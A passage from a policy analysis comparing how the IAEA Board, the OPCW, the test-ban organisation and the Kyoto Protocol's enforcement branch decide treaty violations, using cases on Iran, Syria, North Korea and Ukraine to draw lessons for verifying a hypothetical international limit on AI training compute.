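|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | After the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret enrichment programme | Majority vote | The Security Council condemned Iraq, and inspectors dismantled the programme |
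| Romania, June 1992 | A new government disclosed that the old regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium | No vote | The Board informed the Security Council, which took no action |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Samples contradicted its plutonium declaration, and it refused access to two suspected waste sites | 28–2–4 | The Security Council urged it to comply. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
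| South Korea, November 2004 (no finding) | It disclosed unreported plutonium and enrichment experiments | No vote | The Board expressed serious concern |
| Libya, March 2004 | It admitted a secret weapons programme | No vote | The Board informed the Security Council and commended Libya |
| Iran, September 2005 | It had concealed nuclear work for nearly two decades | 22–1–12 | The Board reported Iran in February 2006 (27–3–5), and UN sanctions began that December |
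| Syria, June 2011 | A building that Israel bombed in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor | 17–6–11 | The Security Council took no action. The Board closed the case in September 2026 |
| Iran, June 2025 | It had not explained traces of undeclared nuclear material | 19–3–11 | The Board reported Iran in September 2026 (23–3–8) |

The North Korean case shows that a board can use a government's secret intelligence. In February 1993 the United States let the agency show Board members satellite images of the suspected waste sites. The images helped the secretariat explain why it wanted a special inspection, and North Korea's refusal to allow that inspection was central to the Board's finding of a violation.

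### Similar violations with different outcomes

The Board does not appear to have treated similar cases the same way. It reported Romania but made no finding against South Korea, and those two cases are probably the closest comparison. Both governments disclosed the experiments themselves and cooperated, and neither had made anything close to the amount of material needed for a bomb. If anything, South Korea's experiments were broader than Romania's. Its scientists had separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%.

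The finding against Romania concerned the conduct of a dictatorship that had since been replaced, so the new government had little reason to object. A finding against South Korea would have embarrassed a sitting government and an ally of the United States. Goldschmidt asks why the Board did not report South Korea or Egypt, which had also failed to declare some nuclear experiments.

The Board could have found South Korea in non-compliance, noted that the country had corrected the problem, and informed the Security Council without asking for action. One defence of its decision not to do so is that a finding would have discouraged other governments from admitting violations, but the findings against Romania and Libya led to no punishment.

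In the first Iranian case, the Board had the essential facts in November 2003 but waited 22 months to find a violation. During that period France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment. The Board made the finding after Iran restarted a uranium conversion plant in August 2005, and made the referral after Iran resumed enrichment work in January 2006. In effect, governments held the finding back as a bargaining tool. That may have been sensible diplomacy, but it meant that the date of the finding depended on the negotiations rather than on when the evidence was strong enough.

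The Board has a better record of getting the facts right. Later evidence did not clear the state in any of the cases before 2025. Syria was the hardest case, since Israel had destroyed the building and Syria had then levelled the site. Only 17 of the 35 members voted for the finding. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026) reports that inspectors watched workers unearth 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. It also reports that the Board confirmed the reactor's configuration was suited to producing material for weapons.

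On 9 September 2026 the Board decided by consensus that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, according to Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The Board can therefore end a finding as well as make one, which gives a new government a way to clear its country's name. Judging by these cases, the Board is more likely to make a finding late, or not at all, than to make a false one.

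### The finding against Iran in June 2025

By 2025 inspectors had been asking Iran for about six years to explain man-made uranium particles at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. The Board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), sets out the Director General's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations, which had belonged to an organised secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. He also concluded that Iran had kept unidentified nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at one of them, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018. The agency did not know where items later removed from the site had gone.

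The Board made three separate findings:

- Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance.
- The agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons.
- The Director General's inability to give an assurance that the programme was peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

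In all of these, the non-compliance was Iran's failure to cooperate, which the inspectors could document from their own letters and visits. None is a finding that Iran was building a bomb. Alvira stresses that people can easily mistake a finding of non-compliance for proof of a secret weapons programme.

In the same resolution the Board put off its report to the Security Council and said it would address the "timing and content" later. Nineteen states voted in favour and 11 abstained. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

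Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Alvira refers to reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it to justify war. An attack on that scale takes months to prepare, so the vote probably did not cause it. But the Board had explicitly supported a diplomatic solution, and it could not control how governments used its finding.

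The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for safety reasons, and Iran suspended cooperation. Before the strikes, the IAEA had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%. If enriched further, that would be enough for 10 nuclear weapons by the agency's measure (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The agency has not been able to verify the stockpile since the strikes.

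### Why the report took 15 months

The Board returned to Iran's case repeatedly after the finding:

- **September 2025:** It again put off the report. On 28 September the Security Council's older resolutions on Iran, including sanctions, came back into force under the procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal, which did not depend on the Board's finding.
- **20 November 2025:** The IAEA's Board asked the Director General to report on Iran before each quarterly meeting and to send the same reports to the Security Council. *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran* gives the vote as 19 to 3 with 12 abstentions.
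- **March 2026:** The Board deferred the report once more.
- **10 June 2026:** In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board recalled its earlier finding and regretted that Iran had not remedied the non-compliance. It offered to "stand ready" for further action, but still did not report the case. The vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions.
- **9 September 2026:** The Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to all the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution.

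The Board made its report 454 days after its finding, compared with 133 days in 2005–06. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which sponsored the September 2026 resolution, explained the delay in a joint statement published by the UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said the Board had wanted to give Iran more time to change course, but that waiting had not improved cooperation. They also called the report a mandatory obligation under the Statute. The obligation was weak because it had no deadline, and the Board postponed the report at five meetings.

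The return of the old UN resolutions probably made a referral less urgent too. The sponsors got sanctions restored in September 2025 without a report from the Board, and from November the Security Council was receiving the Director General's reports on Iran. A referral could add political pressure, but Russia and China were likely to block any new sanctions.

It's hard to say whether waiting helped. Support rose from 19 votes to 23, but the Board's elected membership had changed in the meantime. An earlier referral might not have secured access either, because the war had given Iran a new reason to refuse inspections.

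Iran disputes the basis of the referral. According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, denied that Iran had been in non-compliance and blamed the supposed violations on the attacks on its facilities. That argument may have some force for the bombed sites, which Iran says inspectors cannot enter safely. But the attacks don't explain the Board's 2025 finding, which came before the first strike and concerned conduct going back to 2019.

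In a separate statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four sponsors acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections. But they cited the agency's position that no technical or safety reason now prevented inspectors from visiting the damaged sites.

### What the referral had achieved by December 2026

The Security Council discussed the case on 27 October, after 11 members voted to put it on the agenda. Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The vote was procedural, so neither Russia nor China could veto it. Grossi asked Iran for immediate access. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the Council of a "double standard" for its silence on the American and Israeli attacks.

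The referral therefore led to a public hearing but had not brought the inspectors back. On 13 November the agency reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Grossi suggested gradual technical measures that might let inspectors return. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities.

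Earlier that month, Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume while the United States threatened to attack Iran, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

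Iran may also leave the NPT. The head of its parliament's national security committee said in November that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided on it, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. North Korea made a similar threat in 1993, before the Board had voted on a finding. An inspected state can use the threat of withdrawal against any board, because leaving would end the inspectors' right of access under the treaty.

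### The charge that the Board is political

Critics object that diplomats are judging a technical question. An article in InDepthNews says that most governors come from foreign ministries and sometimes bring in conflicts unrelated to the agency's work. Iran, Russia and China made a similar charge in September 2026, saying that Iran's referral to the UN Security Council "risks politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

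The record gives the critics a fair amount of support. The treatment of South Korea is hard to explain without politics, and diplomacy largely determined when the Board acted on Iran. Russia and China abstained on the Iranian finding in 2005, voted to report Iran in 2006 and opposed every 2025 and 2026 resolution on Iran described above. The evidence differed between the two cases, but so did their relations with the West.

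Defenders of the Board can reply that only states can act on a finding. Inspectors cannot impose sanctions, cut off trade or offer security guarantees, so somebody has to find out whether governments will support the conclusion. The Board's votes have been a good guide to this. In February 2006 all five permanent members of the Security Council voted to report Iran, and the Council imposed sanctions within the year. In 2011 Russia and China voted against the finding on Syria, and the Council did nothing. Their opposition in September 2026 made new sanctions on Iran unlikely.

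This reply is right about enforcement, but it doesn't show that governments must also make the finding. Russia and China could have vetoed action on Syria no matter who had judged the evidence. Voting does, however, commit governments publicly. A state that has voted to declare a violation will find it awkward to carry on as though nothing had happened. It could more easily ignore the finding of an expert panel it had no part in.

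That commitment has a drawback, since the same governments can decline to make a finding against a friendly country. The secretariat limits the damage by giving the facts to every member first. Politics on the Board has affected whether and when it acts much more than the accuracy of its account of what happened.

### State A before a board of governments

Some proposals for an AI agreement copy the IAEA's Board. Inspectors would send their report on State A's 10,000 chips to the Director General, who would have to pass it to the board. State A could speak against a finding and ask its allies to vote against it, but it could not stop the vote on its own.

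The June 2025 finding suggests that the board could rule on State A's refusal to hand over the missing logs, if the agreement required cooperation, and on its false declaration. It could do both without proving that State A trained a model. The board could decide whether eight related training runs count as one by interpreting the agreement, or it could wait until the logs were available.

Delay would be a serious problem. If the board waited 90 days for its next quarterly meeting, State A's site could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 31 times the limit for a single run. A delay as long as the one between the Board's finding on Iran and its report would allow about 155 times the limit. A special session could avoid the wait for a quarterly meeting, as long as the inspectors' report was ready and somebody had the right to call the session. But members could still postpone the decision in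 order to give State A another chance.

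## The chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, which split the power

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Its drafters used the IAEA as their main model, but they divided the job of judging violations among three organs and did not specify which one makes the finding. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates gathering evidence from judging it even more sharply. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network already works.

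### What each organ may do

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets up the three organs of the OPCW. Article IX covers suspected violations and inspections, and Article XII covers penalties.

| Organ | Powers when a party may have broken the treaty |
|---|---|
| Technical Secretariat | Inspects sites, analyses samples, and tells the Council about doubts it cannot clear up with the state |
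| Executive Council, 41 states | Considers doubts and cases of non-compliance, asks the state to put things right by a deadline, makes recommendations to the Conference, and takes grave and urgent cases to the UN |
| Conference, all 193 parties | Reviews compliance, suspends a state's rights, recommends collective measures, and takes grave cases to the UN |

Governments don't see everything the inspectors write. Dorn and Scott explain in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1995) that the report of a routine inspection goes to the Director-General in confidence. The Director-General tries to resolve any uncertainty with the inspected state, with no time limit, and informs the Council only if that fails or if the facts suggest a breach. The Director-General can therefore settle a doubt privately, which the IAEA's Director General cannot do once inspectors have reported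 non-compliance.

The Council has no permanent seats and no vetoes. Each region fills a fixed number of seats, and some of these normally go to the countries with the largest chemical industries. A substantive decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

The Conference cannot expel a party, but Article XII lets it suspend a party's rights without anyone having to vote on whether the party violated the treaty. The Council first asks the party to correct "a situation raising problems with regard to its compliance" by a certain date. If the party fails to do so, the Conference may suspend its rights.

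### Does the Council find violations or only "address concerns"?

After a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of one party's site at another party's request), the Council must "address any concerns" about whether non-compliance has occurred. Another provision directs it to "consider" cases of non-compliance. An accused government could argue that neither verb gives the Council the power to decide whether a violation occurred.

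Dorn and Scott trace the vague wording to the United States, which insisted for almost the whole negotiation that nobody should decide whether a party was complying. It dropped this position in the last days, apparently too late for anyone to redraft the clauses. They argue that the treaty still implies a power to decide. The Council would hardly ask a state to redress a situation without first deciding that something was wrong. And the Conference can suspend a state's rights only "until" it conforms with its obligations, which presupposes that someone has decided it does not.

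Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reaches a similar conclusion, but he infers the Council's power to judge compliance from the voting rules. The Conference must try for consensus and wait 24 hours before it votes, but the Council can vote at once, which makes sense for a body that has to judge urgent cases over objections. Trapp, who was a technical adviser in the negotiations, recalls that some delegates thought each state should assess compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. He also cites the lawyer Thilo Marauhn, who would have the inspectors relate their facts to the specific accusation but leave the decision to the Council.

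The Council's power to request remedies does not fully prove that it can find violations, because it may make a request when it has only "doubts or concerns". Its practice has mostly settled the question. In July 2020, as the security news site HSToday reported, the Council adopted a decision stating that Syria's use of chemical weapons "establishes" that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all of them. The sentence begins as an expression of deep concern, but it is still a formal finding that a party failed to meet its obligations. Because the power to make such findings is only implied, an accused state can go on disputing it. An AI agreement could avoid that dispute by granting the power explicitly in one sentence.

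### Three inquiries into the attacks in Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared a stockpile, which other countries helped destroy, but reports of chemical attacks continued. The Director-General set up a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 to establish whether anyone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to name the attacker (International Peace Institute, 2017).

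In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a separate inquiry, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It held Syria's armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also attributed two attacks with mustard agent to Islamic State. The inquiry needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, but Russia vetoed the renewal three times in October and November 2017, and the inquiry closed that November.

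Governments that wanted the work of identifying perpetrators to continue took the question to the Conference, where Russia had no veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The mandate covered cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used and the earlier inquiry had not issued a report. The Secretariat formed the Investigation and Identification Team for this work.

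The Team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. According to the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the Team concluded that Syrian air force Su-22s dropped sarin bombs on 24 and 30 March, affecting at least 16 and at least 60 people respectively. It also concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the hospital on 25 March, affecting at least 30. The Team had "reasonable grounds to believe" these conclusions, a lower standard than a criminal court would require.

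The Team states that it is not a judicial body, that it cannot assign criminal responsibility to individuals, and that it has no authority to make a final finding of non-compliance. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) nonetheless treated the report as the first time the Secretariat had formally charged a party with a violation. Both descriptions are accurate, because once the Team has named the user of a banned weapon, the Council has little left to decide except whether it believes the evidence.

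### Russia's objection, and the cost of asking a secretariat for names

Russia argued that the Convention gives the Secretariat no power to attribute attacks, that assigning responsibility is up to the Security Council, and that such a large change required a formal amendment. A single party can block an amendment by voting against it, so accepting this argument would have given Russia back its veto.

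Supporters of the decision could point to Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide on any matter within the scope of the Convention and obliges it to take the measures needed to ensure compliance. The article also requires the Secretariat to carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it. The treaty already involved some attribution, too. Its rules for investigating alleged use require inspectors to report information that might identify the origin of a weapon, and the International Peace Institute notes that an investigation under Article IX looks into whether a state party used chemical weapons.

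The supporters seem to have the better legal case. Russia's complaint is stronger as a political point, since almost a quarter of the states that voted for or against the decision opposed giving this task to a staff on whom every party depended. Trapp describes a polarised Council and Conference and a growing controversy over the "wisdom and legality" of such investigations.

The Secretariat also became easier to attack. Two OPCW inspectors disputed the Fact-Finding Mission's conclusions about a 2018 attack on the town of Douma, and Russia and Syria used their leaked objections to discredit the organisation's work in general. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. Years earlier, Dorn and Scott had noticed that inspectors may attach differing observations to a routine inspection report but not to a challenge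 inspection report, and they thought this was possibly an oversight. Dissents would probably do less damage if the organisation published them itself, with a reply, than if they leaked.

Staff who name governments also need protection from those governments. Under Article VIII, the Director-General and the inspectors may not take instructions from any state. But the Conference appoints the Director-General, and in 2002 it dismissed the first one, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States. The vote was 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

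### What the Council and the Conference did about Syria

On 9 July 2020 the Council adopted its decision on Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. China, Iran and Russia voted against. The decision needed 28 votes, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had abstained.

The decision gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and the chemical weapons it still held, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of these things. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in either body, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, a London-based newspaper, 87 countries voted in favour and 15 against, while 34 abstained. Syria still had to accept inspections and destroy its weapons.

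The Conference acted 286 days after the Council's decision and more than four years after the attacks. The investigation took most of that time, partly because the Team did not exist until two years after the attacks. But even once they had the evidence, the two political bodies took over a year to act.

The suspension did not change the Syrian government's behaviour. Losing its vote in The Hague mattered little to a government that was fighting for survival and had Russian protection in the Security Council. In November 2023 the Conference then adopted collective measures, proposed by 48 countries, to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria and support international investigations (OPCW, 2023). These measures were recommendations, and it was up to each government to carry them out.

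### How Syria got its vote back

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave the OPCW the cooperation that the penalties had failed to secure. They opened sites, handed over documents and let the OPCW interview people who had worked on the weapons programme. Abdulghany writes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that in June 2026 they amended the original declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had concealed. The additions confirmed that the original declaration was incomplete, as the Secretariat had said for years.

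The 2021 decision would have restored Syria's rights only after the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every measure on the Council's list. Syria was far from completing them (Abdulghany counts 19 of 26 issues still open even at the end of June 2026), so the parties changed the test in November 2025. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference authorised the Council to decide on reinstatement "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent.

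The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 66 other parties co-sponsored Qatar's draft. The Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) notes that no other member had ever faced this sanction. It also reports that Assad's government had declared 26 locations and that the OPCW suspects there were another 100.

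Work on the remaining weapons continues. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Asharq Al-Awsat describes as the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in Syria since 2014. In early November a team identified what was probably equipment for producing or using such weapons. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the progress but said that investigators still had to identify those responsible for past attacks.

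It would have made little sense to keep the sanction on a government that was digging up its predecessor's bombs. Still, the parties had set a factual condition and then replaced it with a political one when it became inconvenient. A state with powerful allies and a worse record of cooperation might ask for the same treatment, regardless of the decision's wording on precedent.

### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

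Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, called the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the Convention. No party has requested one since the treaty entered into force in 1997. The procedure looks formidable on paper:

1. A party sends its request, and the information behind its suspicion, to the Council and the Director-General at the same time.
2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
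3. The Director-General notifies the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country.
4. The state must provide access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival. It may shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
5. The inspectors have up to 84 hours at the site, and their final report is due within 30 days of the inspection.

States probably avoid challenge inspections for several reasons. An inspection might find nothing. Even at this speed, a state could have about five days to move a small stock of nerve agent, and a clean report would then seem to clear it. The accuser would also have to reveal some of what it knows, and might face a demand to inspect its own military sites in return. After every challenge inspection, the Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should help pay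 for the inspection.

Governments also have less confrontational tools. Under Article IX, a party can ask another questions and expect an answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 parties used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, a Russian opposition leader. Russia responded with questions of its own, and none of the 45 then requested an inspection. A state that has suffered an attack can also ask the Secretariat for technical help, as the United Kingdom did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical was used, and the British government itself blamed Russia.

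Because no party has ever requested a challenge inspection, the first request would look like an extraordinary accusation, which makes parties even less likely to make one. The Secretariat cannot make these inspections routine by starting them itself, because only the parties have the right to request them. An AI agreement that relied on its members to accuse each other could have the same problem. Drafters could avoid this by having inspectors make a number of short-notice visits every year that imply no accusation.

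### The allegations about Ukraine

The Convention forbids using riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare. Russia and Ukraine have each accused the other of using toxic chemicals since 2022. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The same month, the OPCW said that neither side had sufficiently substantiated its allegations.

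Ukraine then asked for technical assistance visits. The OPCW's laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from the front line. UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body* mentions a report on samples from the Dnipropetrovsk region. These visits can show that a banned use of a chemical probably took place, but they aren't meant to establish who was responsible. The Investigation and Identification Team can't do so either, because the Conference limited its existing mandate to Syria.

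In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blames Russia. The UK's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, published by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, says the Secretariat confirmed that the report's methodology met its standards. It calls on the parties to support independent identification by the OPCW as the next step. Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations "absolutely groundless", according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. He said that Ukraine was the one using toxic chemicals and that Russia had asked the Secretariat for assistance in July 2025.

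Russia and Ukraine have each asked for technical help, and the OPCW has not named a perpetrator. The 2018 decision allows the Director-General to lend expertise to a state trying to identify who carried out an attack on its territory, so Ukraine can get some help, but the conclusion would still be Ukraine's. Syria's case suggests that an independent finding would take another vote of the Conference, and this time the accused is Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council with allies to lobby.

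Russia lost its seat on the Council in 2023, when it fell one vote short, and has lost every election since. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* reports that it received 46 votes in November 2026, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reports that the parties elected Ukraine for 2026 to 2028. Ukraine could therefore take part in a Council vote on these allegations, but Russia could not.

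That might make a finding easier to pass, but it would also make the finding easier for Russia to dismiss. If somebody proposed a similar council for AI, the United States and China would notice the example, and each might demand a guaranteed seat before signing.

The OPCW has also been gentle with large powers in other ways. The United States and Russia both missed the Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their declared stockpiles. The Conference had anticipated this and voted in 2011 to let the work continue under extra reporting, with only Iran opposed. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Neither lost any rights. Both had clearly failed to meet an obligation, but they were destroying their weapons under inspection, and a penalty would not have sped up the work.

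### The test-ban treaty, where the experts may not judge

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several have not, including China and the United States. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs the monitoring system in the meantime.

About 300 stations and laboratories record seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles or gases. They send their data to an International Data Centre, where software and analysts work out when and where each event happened and how large it was. The centre sends the raw data and its bulletins to the member states. It also screens out events that look natural by standard criteria, but the test-ban treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on what an event was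 to the member states.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, shows why several kinds of evidence might be useful. More than 20 seismic stations detected the explosion, though it was small. Two weeks later a station in northern Canada picked up radioactive xenon, which analysts traced back to North Korea. Seismic waves can show that there was an explosion, but the gas is much better evidence that it was nuclear. The organisation reported its measurements, and governments drew the conclusion. There was little dispute, because North Korea had announced the test.

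Shared data can also clear a country that is wrongly suspected. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Independent seismologists used records from several countries to place the event under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site, and the US government later accepted that it had not been a nuclear explosion. An official finding in the first week might have been wrong, and open data let outside experts correct the US government's mistake.

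Smaller events are harder to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the test-ban organisation said that its network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, but that this data alone could not establish their cause. If the treaty were in force, a party could request an on-site inspection, which an executive council would have to approve. The council would then review the inspection report and address any concerns about non-compliance, a role the treaty describes in nearly the same words as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Without an inspection, other governments have to choose between the American and Chinese accounts.

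The separation protects the data centre, which can serve rivals for decades because it never accuses anyone in its bulletins. The lack of an official verdict hardly matters for a loud, distinctive event such as a large nuclear explosion, but it does matter for the faint or ambiguous signals that a careful violator would try to produce.

### State A under a split design

If the AI agreement copied the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Director-General would first try to clear up the doubts with State A in private. These talks would have no deadline and could last for months. If State B sent its own questions, State A would have ten days to answer, and in that time the site could perform another 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the limit for a single run.

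State B could also request a challenge inspection. State A could not hide 10,000 chips in five days, which makes it easier to inspect than a state with a few flasks of nerve agent, but it could delete its logs or copy a trained model elsewhere. Using the longest periods the Convention allows, State B would wait about 38 days for the final report:

- Notice before arrival: 12 hours
- Arrival to access: 108 hours
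- Inspection: 84 hours
- Report: 30 days
- Total: 204 hours + 30 days = 38.5 days, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 13 times the limit. The report would at least record how much access State A had given, so if State A withheld the logs, that would become part of the evidence.

The council could then ask State A to open the logs to inspectors on a secure computer within ten days, and to keep the chips idle until then. It could do this without deciding whether State A trained a model or whether eight related runs count as one. If State A missed the deadline, the conference could penalise it for that alone. This option suits the case well because a missed deadline is easy to verify, even if inspectors can never prove what the chips were computing.

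How fast the council and the conference acted would depend on the treaty's wording and its members. If they took 286 days, as they did over Syria, the site could do 98 times as much computation as the limit allows. They could act faster if the council set a shorter deadline and called a special session of the conference, which normally has to meet within 30 days. The weak penalties are a bigger problem. A government that expects a large advantage from a new model is unlikely to give it up to keep its vote. A recommendation to stop selling it chips might hurt, unless it makes its own or the main suppliers ignore the recommendation.

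Inspectors might still have to establish who did the training, even though State A has declared the site as its own. If the operator rents its chips to customers, a foreign company might have done it without the government's knowledge. Inspectors would then have to identify the customer and find out what State A knew. If the agreement did not give them that power from the start, State A could raise the same objection as Russia did in 2018, while other states were waiting for a finding.

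A test-ban design would send the evidence from State A's site to every party and let each judge it. Small states would no longer depend entirely on State B's intelligence, and independent experts could look for an innocent explanation. But unlike earthquake data, State A's raw network records could expose trade secrets, so the data centre could probably circulate only a summary. The other parties would then have to trust the analysts who wrote it.

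## Boards of independent members that rule on violations

The members of the IAEA's Board and the OPCW's Council are governments, so an accused country can ask its allies for their votes. Two other bodies have ruled on violations without a vote by government delegates, though neither had to judge a secret weapons programme. The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, had ten members who sat as individuals and could find a country in non-compliance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can punish companies that break the rules on civil nuclear material.

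### The ten members of Kyoto's enforcement branch

The Kyoto Protocol capped the emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. A country that emitted less than its allowance could sell the difference to one that emitted more. The protocol belongs to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), whose *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) set the rules on violations and created a Compliance Committee with two branches. The facilitative branch gave advice and arranged help, and the enforcement branch decided whether industrialised countries had kept to their caps and accounting rules.

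The conference of the parties elected the enforcement branch's members for four-year terms and had to be satisfied that each had legal experience. Each of the UN's five regions had one seat, small island states had one, and industrialised and developing countries each had two more.

The members' independence had limits. Governments could put forward their own officials, such as René Lefeber, a lawyer at the Dutch foreign ministry, and Oleg Shamanov, a Russian climate negotiator. The branch published how each member voted, so a government could see what its own national had done. About half of the committee's budget of roughly $2.1 million for 2008 and 2009 came from a voluntary fund, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008). The committee also warned in the report that outside experts had no legal immunity for the advice they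 gave the branch.

The members had to seek consensus first. If they failed, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes cast, including a majority of the voting members from industrialised countries and a majority of those from developing countries. The regional allocation of seats normally gave industrialised countries four members and developing countries six. Two of the four members from industrialised countries could therefore block a ruling, but no single member could.

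### From a reviewer's question to a ruling

Most cases began when a team of experts reviewed a country's emissions accounts. If the team found a problem that the country had not fixed, it raised a "question of implementation" in its report. A country could also raise such a question about itself, or about another country if it had supporting information. The branch could not open a case on its own initiative.

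It then had to follow a timetable, with a faster version for disputes over a country's right to trade emissions. These are the standard time limits, which the branch could extend if a case warranted it:

| Stage | Ordinary case | Trading rights |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the question has substance | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Country's written reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Hearing, if the country asks for one | 4 weeks | 2 weeks, including the preliminary finding |
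| Preliminary finding | 4 weeks | (see above) |
| Country's second reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 35 weeks | 14 weeks |

The country could bring its own experts to the hearing but could not attend while the members deliberated. The branch had to give reasons for its decision, whereas a government voting on the IAEA's Board doesn't have to explain its vote.

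Once the branch had found a violation, the rules fixed the main consequences:

- A country over its cap lost 1.3 tonnes of its next allowance for every excess tonne, had to submit a plan and could no longer sell allowances. If it was 10 million tonnes over, it would lose 13 million.
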